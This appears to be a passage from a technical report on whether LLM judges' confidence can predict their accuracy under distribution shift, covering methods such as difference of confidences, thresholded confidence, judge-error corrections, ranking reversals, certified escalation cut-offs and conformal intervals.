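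One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Harder questions directly lower accuracy, but they lower confidence only to the extent that the model detects the difficulty. If it detects only part of the change, it will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This could also explain why judges are overconfident on JudgeBench.

On LifeEval, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models did. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable probability falls. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence doesn't depend on difficulty, and a slope of about 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. The average slope was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, while the older Claude Haiku 3 had one of 0.996.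 The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. A weak response to difficulty is therefore not inevitable in language models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, including several from the frontier of early 2026, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. There were 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

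Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, with accuracies of 76.0% and 82.7%. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a Brier score of 0.367 and an accuracy of 55.3%, even though it was among the newest. Within each model family, larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, so the cheap, fast models that people might choose for large-scale judging could be a poor choice if the judging relies on the model's confidence.

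Contrary to the hard–easy effect, stronger models were often underconfident on the unknowable questions, which were designed to be impossible. They reported 25% confidence, which fits a blind guess, but were right more often than that. Their confidence may have been low because such questions are obviously unanswerable. The LifeEval prompt also makes the difficulty clear by stating how narrow the margin is. A judge reading a long proof with one false step has no similar sign that the task is hard.

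That is one reason not to assume that if a model's confidence is lower when its own answers are doubtful, it will also be lower when its verdicts are doubtful. A judge can also go wrong by favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first, and neither bias necessarily lowers its confidence. In their closest test to judging, Michael and colleagues had models rate other models' answers, about half of which were correct. The models were overconfident there too. But confidence in that test was the probability a model gave that the answer was correct, so overconfidence meant leniency towards wrong answers.

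Five models, or close versions of them, appear in both LifeEval and Tian and colleagues' test of judges, and all five had a larger calibration error as judges. GPT-4o's error was 0.085 on LifeEval and 0.393 on JudgeBench, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.031 and 0.121. Models may be worse at estimating their own accuracy when they judge than when they answer questions, but the tests also differ in difficulty and probably in scoring rules. The choice of question-answering test made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4, whose error was 0.063 on LifeEval but 0.169 on ConfidenceBench, close to its 0.180 as a judge on JudgeBench. To separate the effect of judging from that of difficulty, researchers would need to have the same models both answer and judge the same questions.

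## Can the change in confidence predict accuracy on the new test set?

A confidence shift predicts the change in accuracy only if the judge is about as overconfident on the target set as on the source set. Image classifiers met this condition closely enough for the method to work fairly well. For LLM judges that move from an easy benchmark to a hard one, the method would probably have overestimated accuracy by 6 to 27 percentage points.

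Write a for accuracy, c for mean confidence and o = c − a for overconfidence, with the subscripts s and t for the source and target sets. Then

aₜ − aₛ = (cₜ − cₛ) − (oₜ − oₛ)

Measuring the confidence shift, cₜ − cₛ, requires only running the judge. The change in overconfidence, oₜ − oₛ, depends on accuracy on the target set, so measuring it also requires labels for that set. Any method that predicts accuracy without those labels has to rely on an assumption instead.

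### Difference of confidences

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the simplest assumption, that overconfidence stays the same. The predicted accuracy on the target set is then

aₛ + (cₜ − cₛ)

If a classifier is 76% accurate on the source set and its mean confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.70, the prediction is 62%.

They tested the idea on 12 types of image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The target sets included newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. The table shows the average error of four predictions.

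| Predicted accuracy on the target set | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Same as on the source set | 0.23 |
| Mean confidence on the target set | 0.092 |
| Source accuracy plus the confidence shift | 0.072 |
| Source accuracy plus a change fitted by regression | 0.050 |

For the regression, Guillory and colleagues fitted a line relating the change in accuracy to the change in confidence on artificially corrupted images, such as blurred ones. They then used the line to predict the change in accuracy on the natural target sets. This method needs labels for the corrupted images but not for the target sets.

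Adding the confidence shift to source accuracy predicts target accuracy better than raw mean confidence does, because it cancels some of the overconfidence. Raw mean confidence is wrong by oₜ, the overconfidence on the target set, whereas this sum is wrong by oₜ − oₛ, where oₛ is the overconfidence on the source set. If a classifier is overconfident by 0.08 on the source set and 0.15 on the target set, raw mean confidence is off by 0.15 and the sum is off by 0.07. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the source set, the two predictions are identical.

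Later results fit this explanation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) compared the two predictions before and after temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single number to improve calibration on the source set. On natural shifts from ImageNet, the error was 18.1 percentage points for raw mean confidence and 8.1 for difference of confidences before scaling, and 6.0 and 5.8 after. Difference of confidences therefore lost most of its advantage once the confidences were scaled.

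The method did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Accuracy was 87 points lower than on the source set. Even with the regression, Guillory and colleagues' predictions of accuracy were off by 39 points on average, or 29 when they fitted the line on natural shifts. JudgeBench's questions were selected in a similar but less extreme way, since its makers kept questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently.

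They also tried predicting accuracy from how easily a separate model could tell source images from target images. On natural shifts, this was hardly better than assuming accuracy would stay the same. Measuring how different two test sets look is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how the model's confidence changes between them.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues replaced the mean with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

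1. Measure accuracy on the labelled source set.
2. Find a cut-off such that the share of source items with confidence above it equals that accuracy.
3. Apply the same cut-off to the unlabelled target set. The share of items above it is the predicted accuracy.

Here is an invented example with ten verdicts from each set, sorted by confidence.

| Rank | Source confidence | Source outcome | Target confidence |
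|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.93 | wrong | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.77 | right | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.52 |

Seven of the ten source verdicts are right, so the cut-off must leave seven above it. Any value between 0.70 and 0.77, such as 0.75, does this. Five target verdicts lie above 0.75, so the predicted accuracy is 50%.

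The cut-off doesn't perfectly separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The third source verdict is wrong but above the cut-off, and the ninth is right but below it. These two mistakes cancel out, and the method relies on such mistakes also cancelling out on the target set.

Difference of confidences predicts a different accuracy from the same data, 64.5%, because mean confidence falls by 0.055, from 0.807 to 0.752. Raw mean confidence would predict 75.2%. The count changes more than the mean here because two verdicts crossed the cut-off, although mean confidence fell only slightly.

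Garg and colleagues tested the method on images, Amazon reviews and online comments. For the two text datasets, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, as a classifier. The table shows average errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. In the last two rows, the target images belong to the same broad classes as the training images but show kinds that were not in the training data.

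| Target data | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| New kinds within 13 broad classes | 21.6 | 21.2 | 10.3 |
| New kinds within 26 classes of objects | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

Thresholded confidence had the lowest error in every row, but it was still off by 10 to 20 points on the new kinds, which are arguably the closest match to a judge facing unfamiliar tasks. On another set of this type, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression line for difference of confidences on familiar kinds. This cut its error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still higher than the 10.2 points that thresholded confidence had without any fitting.

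The method provably works in one simple case. A classifier uses two features, one that always indicates the right class and a shortcut that usually does. It makes mistakes only when the features conflict, and its confidence is lower in those cases. If the shortcut fails more often on the target set, more items fall below the confidence cut-off, and the count tracks accuracy. But if the reliable feature also becomes weaker on the target set, the method can overestimate accuracy. A judge that relies on answer length would be a similar case only if its confidence dropped whenever length and quality favored different answers.

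### Tests on language models and judges

Researchers have since used both methods on larger language models, mostly as baselines. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared them with a method based on agreement, using fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models. The agreement method estimates accuracy from how agreement between models changes from source to target, on the assumption that accuracy changes along the same line. Where that relationship was strong, the agreement method was much more accurate. On the question-answering test SQuAD, the next best method based on confidence had up to 20% more error.

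Other work has adapted the cut-off to settings closer to judging. For models that handle images and text, *Ranked from Within* (2024) sets the cut-off on an existing benchmark and applies it to a new one. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024) computes an estimate from each labeled task and averages the estimates. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses a separate cut-off for each predicted class to offset class imbalance. Separate cut-offs could suit pairwise judges, whose confidence in a tie may mean something different from their confidence in a preference.

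No one seems to have published a test of either method on the verdicts of LLM judges. Recent work on judges has taken a different approach. *Metric Match* (2026), for example, uses synthetic labels to choose which items people should label, so it needs fewer human labels but still needs some.

The results of Radharapu and colleagues allow a rough test of difference of confidences, with RewardBench as the source set and JudgeBench as the target set. The calculation below is original to this report and assumes, as before, that the judges were overconfident at every level of confidence on JudgeBench. The predictions are ranges because the study gives only limits for mean confidence on RewardBench.

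| Judge | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.699–0.775 | 0.549 | 0.150–0.226 |
| Llama 70B | 0.744–0.834 | 0.644 | 0.100–0.190 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.877–0.931 | 0.797 | 0.080–0.134 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.805–0.819 | 0.549 | 0.256–0.270 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.768–0.902 | 0.669 | 0.099–0.233 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.846–0.932 | 0.776 | 0.070–0.156 |
| Llama Scout | 0.642–0.776 | 0.578 | 0.064–0.198 |
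| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.905–0.943 | 0.797 | 0.108–0.146 |

The method overestimates accuracy for all eight judges, by 0.12 to 0.19 on average. Assuming no change in accuracy would be off by 0.19, and using raw mean confidence would be off by 0.15, so the method may not beat either. This is expected from the arithmetic above, because the judges were fairly well calibrated on RewardBench. There was little overconfidence to cancel, and most of the overconfidence on JudgeBench was new.

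Fitting a line wouldn't easily fix this, because each judge would need its own, fitted on several labelled sets that resemble the target. Llama 70B's accuracy fell about 2 to 4 times as much as its confidence, while J1 Llama 8B's fell about 8 to 12 times as much. Reasoning models adjust their confidence to difficulty fairly well when they answer questions, so newer judges may do better, but no published data show this for judging.

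Testing thresholded confidence in the same way requires the confidence of every verdict. One practical problem with using it on judges is that their stated confidence tends to come in round numbers, which can make step 2 impossible. In the report's first example of ten verdicts, accuracy was 0.60, but a cut-off could leave only four, eight or all ten verdicts above it, not the six needed to match that accuracy.

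Chain-of-thought prompts cause the opposite problem by pushing nearly all confidences close to 1. If GPT-4o's verdicts on Olympic 2024 were the source set, at least 31.6% of them would have to fall below the cut-off, because its accuracy there was at most 0.684, the figure for its most confident band. Since its mean confidence was 0.968, the cut-off would have to be about 0.90 or higher. Small differences between very high probabilities would then determine the predicted accuracy.

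### GPT-4o on the Olympic questions

Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o's mean confidence with a chain-of-thought prompt was 0.940 on MT-Bench and 0.968 on Olympic 2024. The difference of confidences method therefore predicts that GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.028 higher on Olympic 2024. Its accuracy there was at most 0.684, so the prediction can be right only if its accuracy on MT-Bench was 0.656 or lower.

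The change in confidence seems unlikely to predict accuracy on the new test set. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, an earlier model, agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench more than 80% of the time. If GPT-4o did about as well on MT-Bench, its accuracy fell by at least 11 percentage points on the new test set while its confidence rose.

The example can only illustrate how the method might fail, because nobody labelled the MT-Bench answers that GPT-4o judged. The candidate models also differed between the two sets, and every tie on Olympic 2024 counts as an error. The shift of 0.028 may be sampling noise, since its standard error could be as large as 0.03 if the confidences varied widely.

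### Three limits on what confidence can reveal

Afrin and Shihab proved three results that apply to any judge, including the newest. In their set-up, the judge gives the probability that an answer is correct, but the same mathematics applies to its confidence in a verdict.

**Calibration error is at least the gap between accuracy and mean confidence.** Calibration error here is ECE with a separate group for each confidence value. Gaps in opposite directions cancel when one compares the averages, but not in ECE, so

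calibration error ≥ |a − c|

Suppose a judge's accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.85 on the source set, and on the target set its accuracy is 0.60 and its mean confidence is 0.82. Accuracy has fallen by 0.25 and confidence by only 0.03, so the calibration error on the target set is at least the difference, 0.22. If accuracy and mean confidence differ on the source set, that gap (accuracy minus confidence) also has to be subtracted.

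The bound can prove that calibration is bad but never that it is good. It also requires labels for the target set, because it uses accuracy on that set.

**Two target sets can look identical and have the same accuracy, yet differ completely in calibration.** The proof uses the earlier scores of 1/4 and 3/4. The numbers below are for 200 answers, half at each score.

| | Correct answers among 100 scored 1/4 | Correct answers among 100 scored 3/4 | Share correct overall | Calibration error |
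|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source set | 25 | 75 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Target set A | 25 | 75 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Target set B | 75 | 25 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On target set B, the low scores are too low by 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and the high scores are too high by the same amount. The calibration error is therefore (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The mean score is 1/2 on all three sets, so the confidence shift is zero. Difference of confidences predicts an accuracy of 1/2 for both target sets, which is exactly right. Thresholded confidence makes the same correct prediction with any cut-off between 1/4 and 3/4. A method can therefore predict overall accuracy perfectly even when the meaning of the scores has completely reversed. On target set B, the AUROC is 0.25, so anyone who trusted the high scores would do worse than by choosing at random.

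A less extreme version works for pairwise verdicts. Suppose half of a judge's verdicts have a confidence of 0.6 and half 0.9, and each group's accuracy on the source set equals its confidence. If the two groups' accuracies swap on the target set, overall accuracy stays at 0.75, but calibration error rises from 0 to 0.3.

**Without target labels or assumptions, no method can guarantee a calibration error below 1/4.** Suppose every input in the target set is the same, and the answer is correct with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method must report the same probability q. Its error is |q − 1/4| in the first case and |q − 3/4| in the second. The larger of these errors is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 1/4.

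The true limit is worse. If the two probabilities are 0 and 1, the same argument shows that no method can guarantee an error below 1/2. Always reporting 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so unlabelled data don't improve this guarantee.

This result concerns calibration, but Garg and colleagues proved a similar one for accuracy. Without assumptions about the classifier or the type of shift, no method of estimating accuracy works in every case. Knowing that the shift must be one of two common types isn't enough either. For example, the judge from the first section gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. On the source set, 70% of answers are correct, so 62% get a high score. On the target set, only 47% get a high score.

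If this is a label shift, 45% of the answers are correct, and the judge still classifies 80% of answers correctly. If it is a covariate shift and the high and low scores are as reliable as before, 62% of the answers are correct, and the judge classifies 76% correctly. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Reading large, small and zero shifts

If the judge and prompt stay the same, a confidence shift too large to be due to chance is enough to conclude that the test material is different. Any conclusion about accuracy also requires one of the assumptions below.

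| Observation | Possible inference | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Accuracy fell | Overconfidence didn't fall by as much as confidence |
| Large rise | Accuracy rose | Overconfidence rose by less than confidence |
| Small shift | Accuracy changed little | Overconfidence changed little |
| No shift | Accuracy is the same | Overconfidence is the same |
| Any of these | A confidence of 0.8 means what it did before | Accuracy at each level of confidence is the same |

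A large fall in confidence is the safest basis for inferring a change in accuracy, because overconfidence usually grows when material gets harder. The size of the fall is less informative. In LeVine and colleagues' study, for example, translating the texts probably lowered confidence more than accuracy. A large rise in confidence is weaker evidence, since a judge's overconfidence can grow along with its confidence, as GPT-4o's may have done on the Olympic questions.

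If overconfidence changes by at most b between the two sets, accuracy on the target set lies within b of the value predicted by difference of confidences. For example, if a judge's accuracy is 0.85 on the original set and its average confidence falls by 0.03 on the target set, the predicted accuracy is 0.82. If b is 0.05, the actual accuracy is between 0.77 and 0.87. But in the calculation for the eight judges, overconfidence rose by 0.06 to 0.27. With b at 0.27, the accuracy in this example could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1, a range too wide to be useful.

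Accuracy can also change when confidence does not. Qwen 32B's samples probably agreed with each other about as much on maths pairs as on programming pairs, but its accuracy on the two sets differed by 28 points.

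## What does a shift do to scores, rankings and cut-offs set on a common benchmark?

A score corrected for judge errors is biased on a new test set if the judge's error rates have changed. The available data suggest they can change a lot. Rankings are less affected, but they can reverse when a judge makes more mistakes about one candidate than about another. Cut-offs on confidence can come with a guarantee, but it applies only to data like those used to set them. When researchers set 90% intervals on one set of summaries and applied them to another, the intervals contained the human score between 18% and 93% of the time.

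### Scores

Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong, and the candidate's score is the share of answers that pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this pass rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that the judge passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true share of right answers is θ, the expected pass rate is

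p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 of the answers from a candidate that gets half of them right. The correction recovers the true score, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. If the candidate gets only 30% right on a harder set, the pass rate is 0.48 and the corrected score is still exact, at 0.30. But if specificity drops to 0.6 on the new set while half the answers are still right, the pass rate is 0.65, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 0.58 instead of 0.50.

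The table compares this correction with two alternatives in the same invented cases. The fixed-offset method, a simple form of prediction-powered inference, subtracts 0.10, the gap between the pass rate and the true rate on the source set. The other method uses the share of answers under each verdict that are right on the source set, which is 75% for passed answers and 12.5% for failed ones.

| Target set | True rate | Pass rate | Sensitivity and specificity | Fixed offset | Reliability of each verdict |
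|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fewer right answers | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Lower specificity | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Correcting by sensitivity and specificity is exact under a label shift, when only the share of right answers changes. In the last row it does worst of the three, because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 0.6 here, and the smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies a change in error rates. In general, the corrected score is too high by

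[(1 − θ) · (fall in specificity) − θ · (fall in sensitivity)] / J

so falls in both can partly cancel.

Lee and colleagues ran a simulation in which the share of correct answers in the labelled data varied from 25% to 75% while the share in the test data stayed at 50%. Their correction stayed unbiased, unlike the alternatives. However, the simulation held the judge's error rates constant, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't test the assumption that those rates are the same on both sets. They defend the assumption by saying that people normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets. This seems a weak reason when the new answers may be harder to judge.

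In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges read a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with the final answer letter removed, and decide whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows the error rates of one judge, Mistral Large, on answers by one candidate, Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
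|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.947 | 0.569 | 0.516 |
| Engineering | 0.650 | 0.796 | 0.446 |
| Biology | 0.988 | 0.395 | 0.382 |
| Law | 0.842 | 0.342 | 0.184 |

Specificity ranged from 0.34 to 0.80 across the four subjects, even though they belong to one benchmark and the judge, prompt and candidate were the same throughout. Correcting scores with the judge's error rates on maths would have lowered Qwen's pass rate in law from 0.698 to only 0.52, against a true accuracy of 0.308. In biology, it would have lowered the pass rate from 0.826 to 0.77, against a true accuracy of 0.718. The correction would have removed about half the error in both subjects, which is useful but still leaves a large bias.

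The correction can help even less when a judge moves from an easy set to a hard one. Radharapu and colleagues' J1 Llama 8B was right on 84.4% of pairs on RewardBench and 54.9% on JudgeBench. Suppose it errs equally often whichever answer is better. A candidate that truly wins 70% of comparisons on JudgeBench would then appear to win 52%, and correcting with the RewardBench error rates would raise this only to 53%.

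Measuring the judge's error rates again on the target set solves the problem, but it requires human labels, which might be more useful if used directly. With 100 right and 100 wrong labelled answers, the correction in the first example has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of further answers. Averaging the human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers gives a margin of about 7 points.

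Lee and colleagues work out when it is worth combining a judge's labels with human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and the true score must not be too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier. Combining the labels is therefore least worthwhile on hard material, where error rates measured earlier are also least reliable.

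### Rankings

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two candidates, the difference between their expected pass rates is J times the true difference. A shift that makes the judge worse for all candidates alike therefore shrinks the gaps but keeps the order correct, as long as J stays positive. If J halves, it takes roughly four times as many questions to detect the same true difference.

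A ranking can reverse when the errors differ between candidates. Let candidate A get 60% of answers right and candidate B 55%, and let the judge pass 90% of right answers from both. It fails 70% of A's wrong answers but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B makes its mistakes more fluently. A's pass rate is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66 and B's is 0.495 + 0.18 = 0.675, so B comes out ahead. With equal sensitivities, this happens whenever

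(1 − θ_B) · d > J · (θ_A − θ_B)

where d is how much lower specificity is for B, and J is the judge's value for A. In the example, 0.045 is greater than 0.030. Correcting both scores with A's error rates makes things worse, widening B's false lead from 0.015 to 0.025. A shared correction divides the difference by J and so can never restore the right order.

Fiedler observed such a reversal in biology. Gemma 3 12B was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 0.048. Both his judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma's right answers but no more than 3% of Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen. "Shared" means he measured the error rates only on Qwen's answers.

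| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Shared correction | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Separate correction for each candidate | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| Refined offset method for each candidate | +0.149 | +0.137 |

The 95% intervals for the shared correction lay entirely below zero, which would have led to a confident choice of the wrong winner. Separate corrections avoided this, but their intervals were too wide to be informative (−0.635 to +0.528 for Mistral Large). PPI++, the refined offset method, identified the right winner, but its estimate of the lead was about three times too large.

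Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate and the difference between the two values before trusting a shared correction. In biology, the difference was −0.289 for Mistral Large and −0.347 for Gemma 4 31B, a clear sign of a problem. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still failed. With Mistral Large as judge, it gave Qwen a lead of 0.089 and an interval that excluded zero, although the candidates' true accuracies differed by only 0.003. The check can therefore detect a problem but can't rule one out, especially when candidates are nearly tied.

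When a new model comes out and its answers have no human labels yet, evaluators may be tempted to reuse another model's calibration. Fine-tuned judges have a related problem. They learn from one generation of models' answers, and Singh and colleagues found that they lose accuracy on newer answers and unseen questions. Judges trained on newer answers had less trouble with older ones. Continuing to train a judge as new answers arrived balanced old and new answers better than training on only one kind. Safety judges, which decide whether a model's output is harmful, can also pass validation on standard data and then become less reliable on shifted data.

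### Cut-offs for accepting a verdict

Under selective evaluation, one accepts a judge's verdict if its confidence reaches a cut-off and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge or a person. A shift in confidence changes how many cases go to that second stage. If confidences are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, half of the verdicts pass a cut-off of 0.8. If every confidence then falls by 0.05, only 37.5% pass. Sending more cases to the second stage costs more but isn't necessarily harmful. The greater danger is that the verdicts above the cut-off become less accurate, which one can't detect from confidence alone.

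Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the cut-off so that accepted verdicts come with a guarantee:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ cut-off) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the highest disagreement rate the user will tolerate. The procedure uses a few hundred pairs with human labels:

1. Start with a very strict cut-off, such as 0.999, and count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people.
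2. Compute an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate, which allows for the small sample.
3. If the limit is at most α, loosen the cut-off and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last cut-off that passed.

For example, let α be 10% and let the upper limit hold with 90% confidence. If 12 of the 200 verdicts above 0.90 are wrong, the limit is about 9% and the 0.90 cut-off passes. If 20 of the 250 verdicts above 0.85 are wrong, the observed rate is 8%, but the limit is about 11%, which is above 10%, so the procedure keeps 0.90. The chance that an unlucky sample leads to a cut-off with a true disagreement rate above 10% is then at most 10%.

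The guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence is badly calibrated, but fewer verdicts then pass. To improve calibration, Jung and colleagues had the judge simulate several human annotators by showing it a few preferences from each, then averaged its probabilities across the simulations. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

They also arranged three judges in a chain, from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and left a case undecided if none was confident enough. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, the chain decided 63.2% of cases and reached the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A confidence cut-off of 0.85 for GPT-4, set as if its confidence were calibrated, reached the target in 0.1% of splits.

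The proof assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested the method when this assumption was broken, by dividing Chatbot Arena so that no candidate model appeared in both the calibration and test data. The method still met its 85% target in 91.0% of splits, although the share of cases it decided fell to 55.4%.

However, this test used unseen candidates, not unfamiliar tasks. The questions came from the same platform, and the same kind of user voted on the answers. The models were also split at random, so either half could contain strong and weak models, whereas in practice new models tend to be stronger than old ones. Results could be much worse on an unfamiliar task. For example, on the Olympic questions, only 68.4% of the verdicts that GPT-4o gave with confidence above 0.8 were right.

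In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified cut-offs on a wider range of shifts. They studied decision models, which choose from a list of options and give each a probability, rather than judges as such. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models and set cut-offs with a similar procedure, using data from familiar tasks and from two other tasks that stood in for a shift. They then tried the cut-offs in nine shifted settings, including bank customers' requests, financial news and altered lists of options. Each model was trained three times, which gave 27 tests per model. The table shows in how many tests the error rate exceeded the 10% target.

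| How the model decides when to answer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cut-off on the highest probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Certified cut-off on a learned risk score | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Answer only if a conformal prediction set has one option | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |

If the guarantee had carried over to the new settings, we would expect the certified cut-offs to fail no more than about three times in 27. The learned score combines the highest probability with its margin over the next option, the number of options and the overall spread of the probabilities. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the learned score did better because one cut-off on the highest probability can't suit both a choice among 4 options and a choice among 77. Similarly, one cut-off would probably not suit both a judge's pairwise verdicts and its scores from 0 to 9.

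The tests share many items, so the counts are only a rough guide. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the larger one had fewer failures with all three rules. A stricter target of 5% didn't help much, because cut-offs certified on familiar tasks alone mostly avoided failures by making the models abstain. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. On the bank and news tasks, 30% to 60% of even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong, so no cut-off could have safely accepted many of its decisions.

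Results are more encouraging for stronger systems, at least when people reset the cut-off for each new task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes a cheap commercial decision model, JEV, that passes uncertain cases to GPT-6. With a cut-off fixed in advance on other questions from the same benchmarks, the two models together were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 pairs, at 41% of the cost. JEV passed 25% of pairs to GPT-6 on RewardBench and 65% on the harder JudgeBench, so its confidence did fall on harder material.

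The researchers then ran the system live on two new workloads, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. They had chosen new cut-offs with 100 labels from each workload, so the result doesn't show that an old cut-off would have worked. JEV's confidence was less helpful when the wrong answer was more polished in style, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.84 when the styles matched. On long prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge they tried was confident but close to chance.

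### Intervals around a judge's score

Conformal prediction turns a judge's score into an interval that should contain the human score with a chosen probability. The simplest version uses a high quantile of the gaps between the judge's scores and human scores on labelled answers as the margin. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest gap. If that gap is 0.8 points, a new score of 4.1 gets the interval 3.3 to 4.9. The coverage, or share of intervals that contain the human score, is at least 90% on average. This guarantee requires the labelled and new answers to be exchangeable, so that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

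Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried more elaborate versions that predict the human score from the judge's probabilities for each rating. They used SummEval, a set of news article summaries, and DialSumm, a set of dialogue summaries. People had rated the summaries in both sets from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities. When the labelled and new summaries both came from SummEval, their preferred method had 89% to 91% coverage. They then used each set to calibrate intervals for the other. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage among three judges: GPT-4o mini, a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B.

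| Quality | SummEval to DialSumm | After adjustment | DialSumm to SummEval | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 46.6–79.1% | 57.0–86.5% | 27.2–53.7% | 82.4–92.1% |
| Consistency | 18.5–24.0% | 30.6–31.3% | 37.8–66.5% | 59.3–80.5% |
| Coherence | 72.0–92.7% | 76.6–94.4% | 48.3–56.5% | 57.4–63.3% |
| Relevance | 81.9–87.4% | 87.1–91.6% | 77.6–82.8% | 84.5–90.9% |

The adjustment moves the ends of an interval to ratings that people could have given, so the interval can take in a human rating that it had narrowly missed. Only one of the 24 combinations of judge, quality and direction reached 90% before the adjustment, and six did afterwards.

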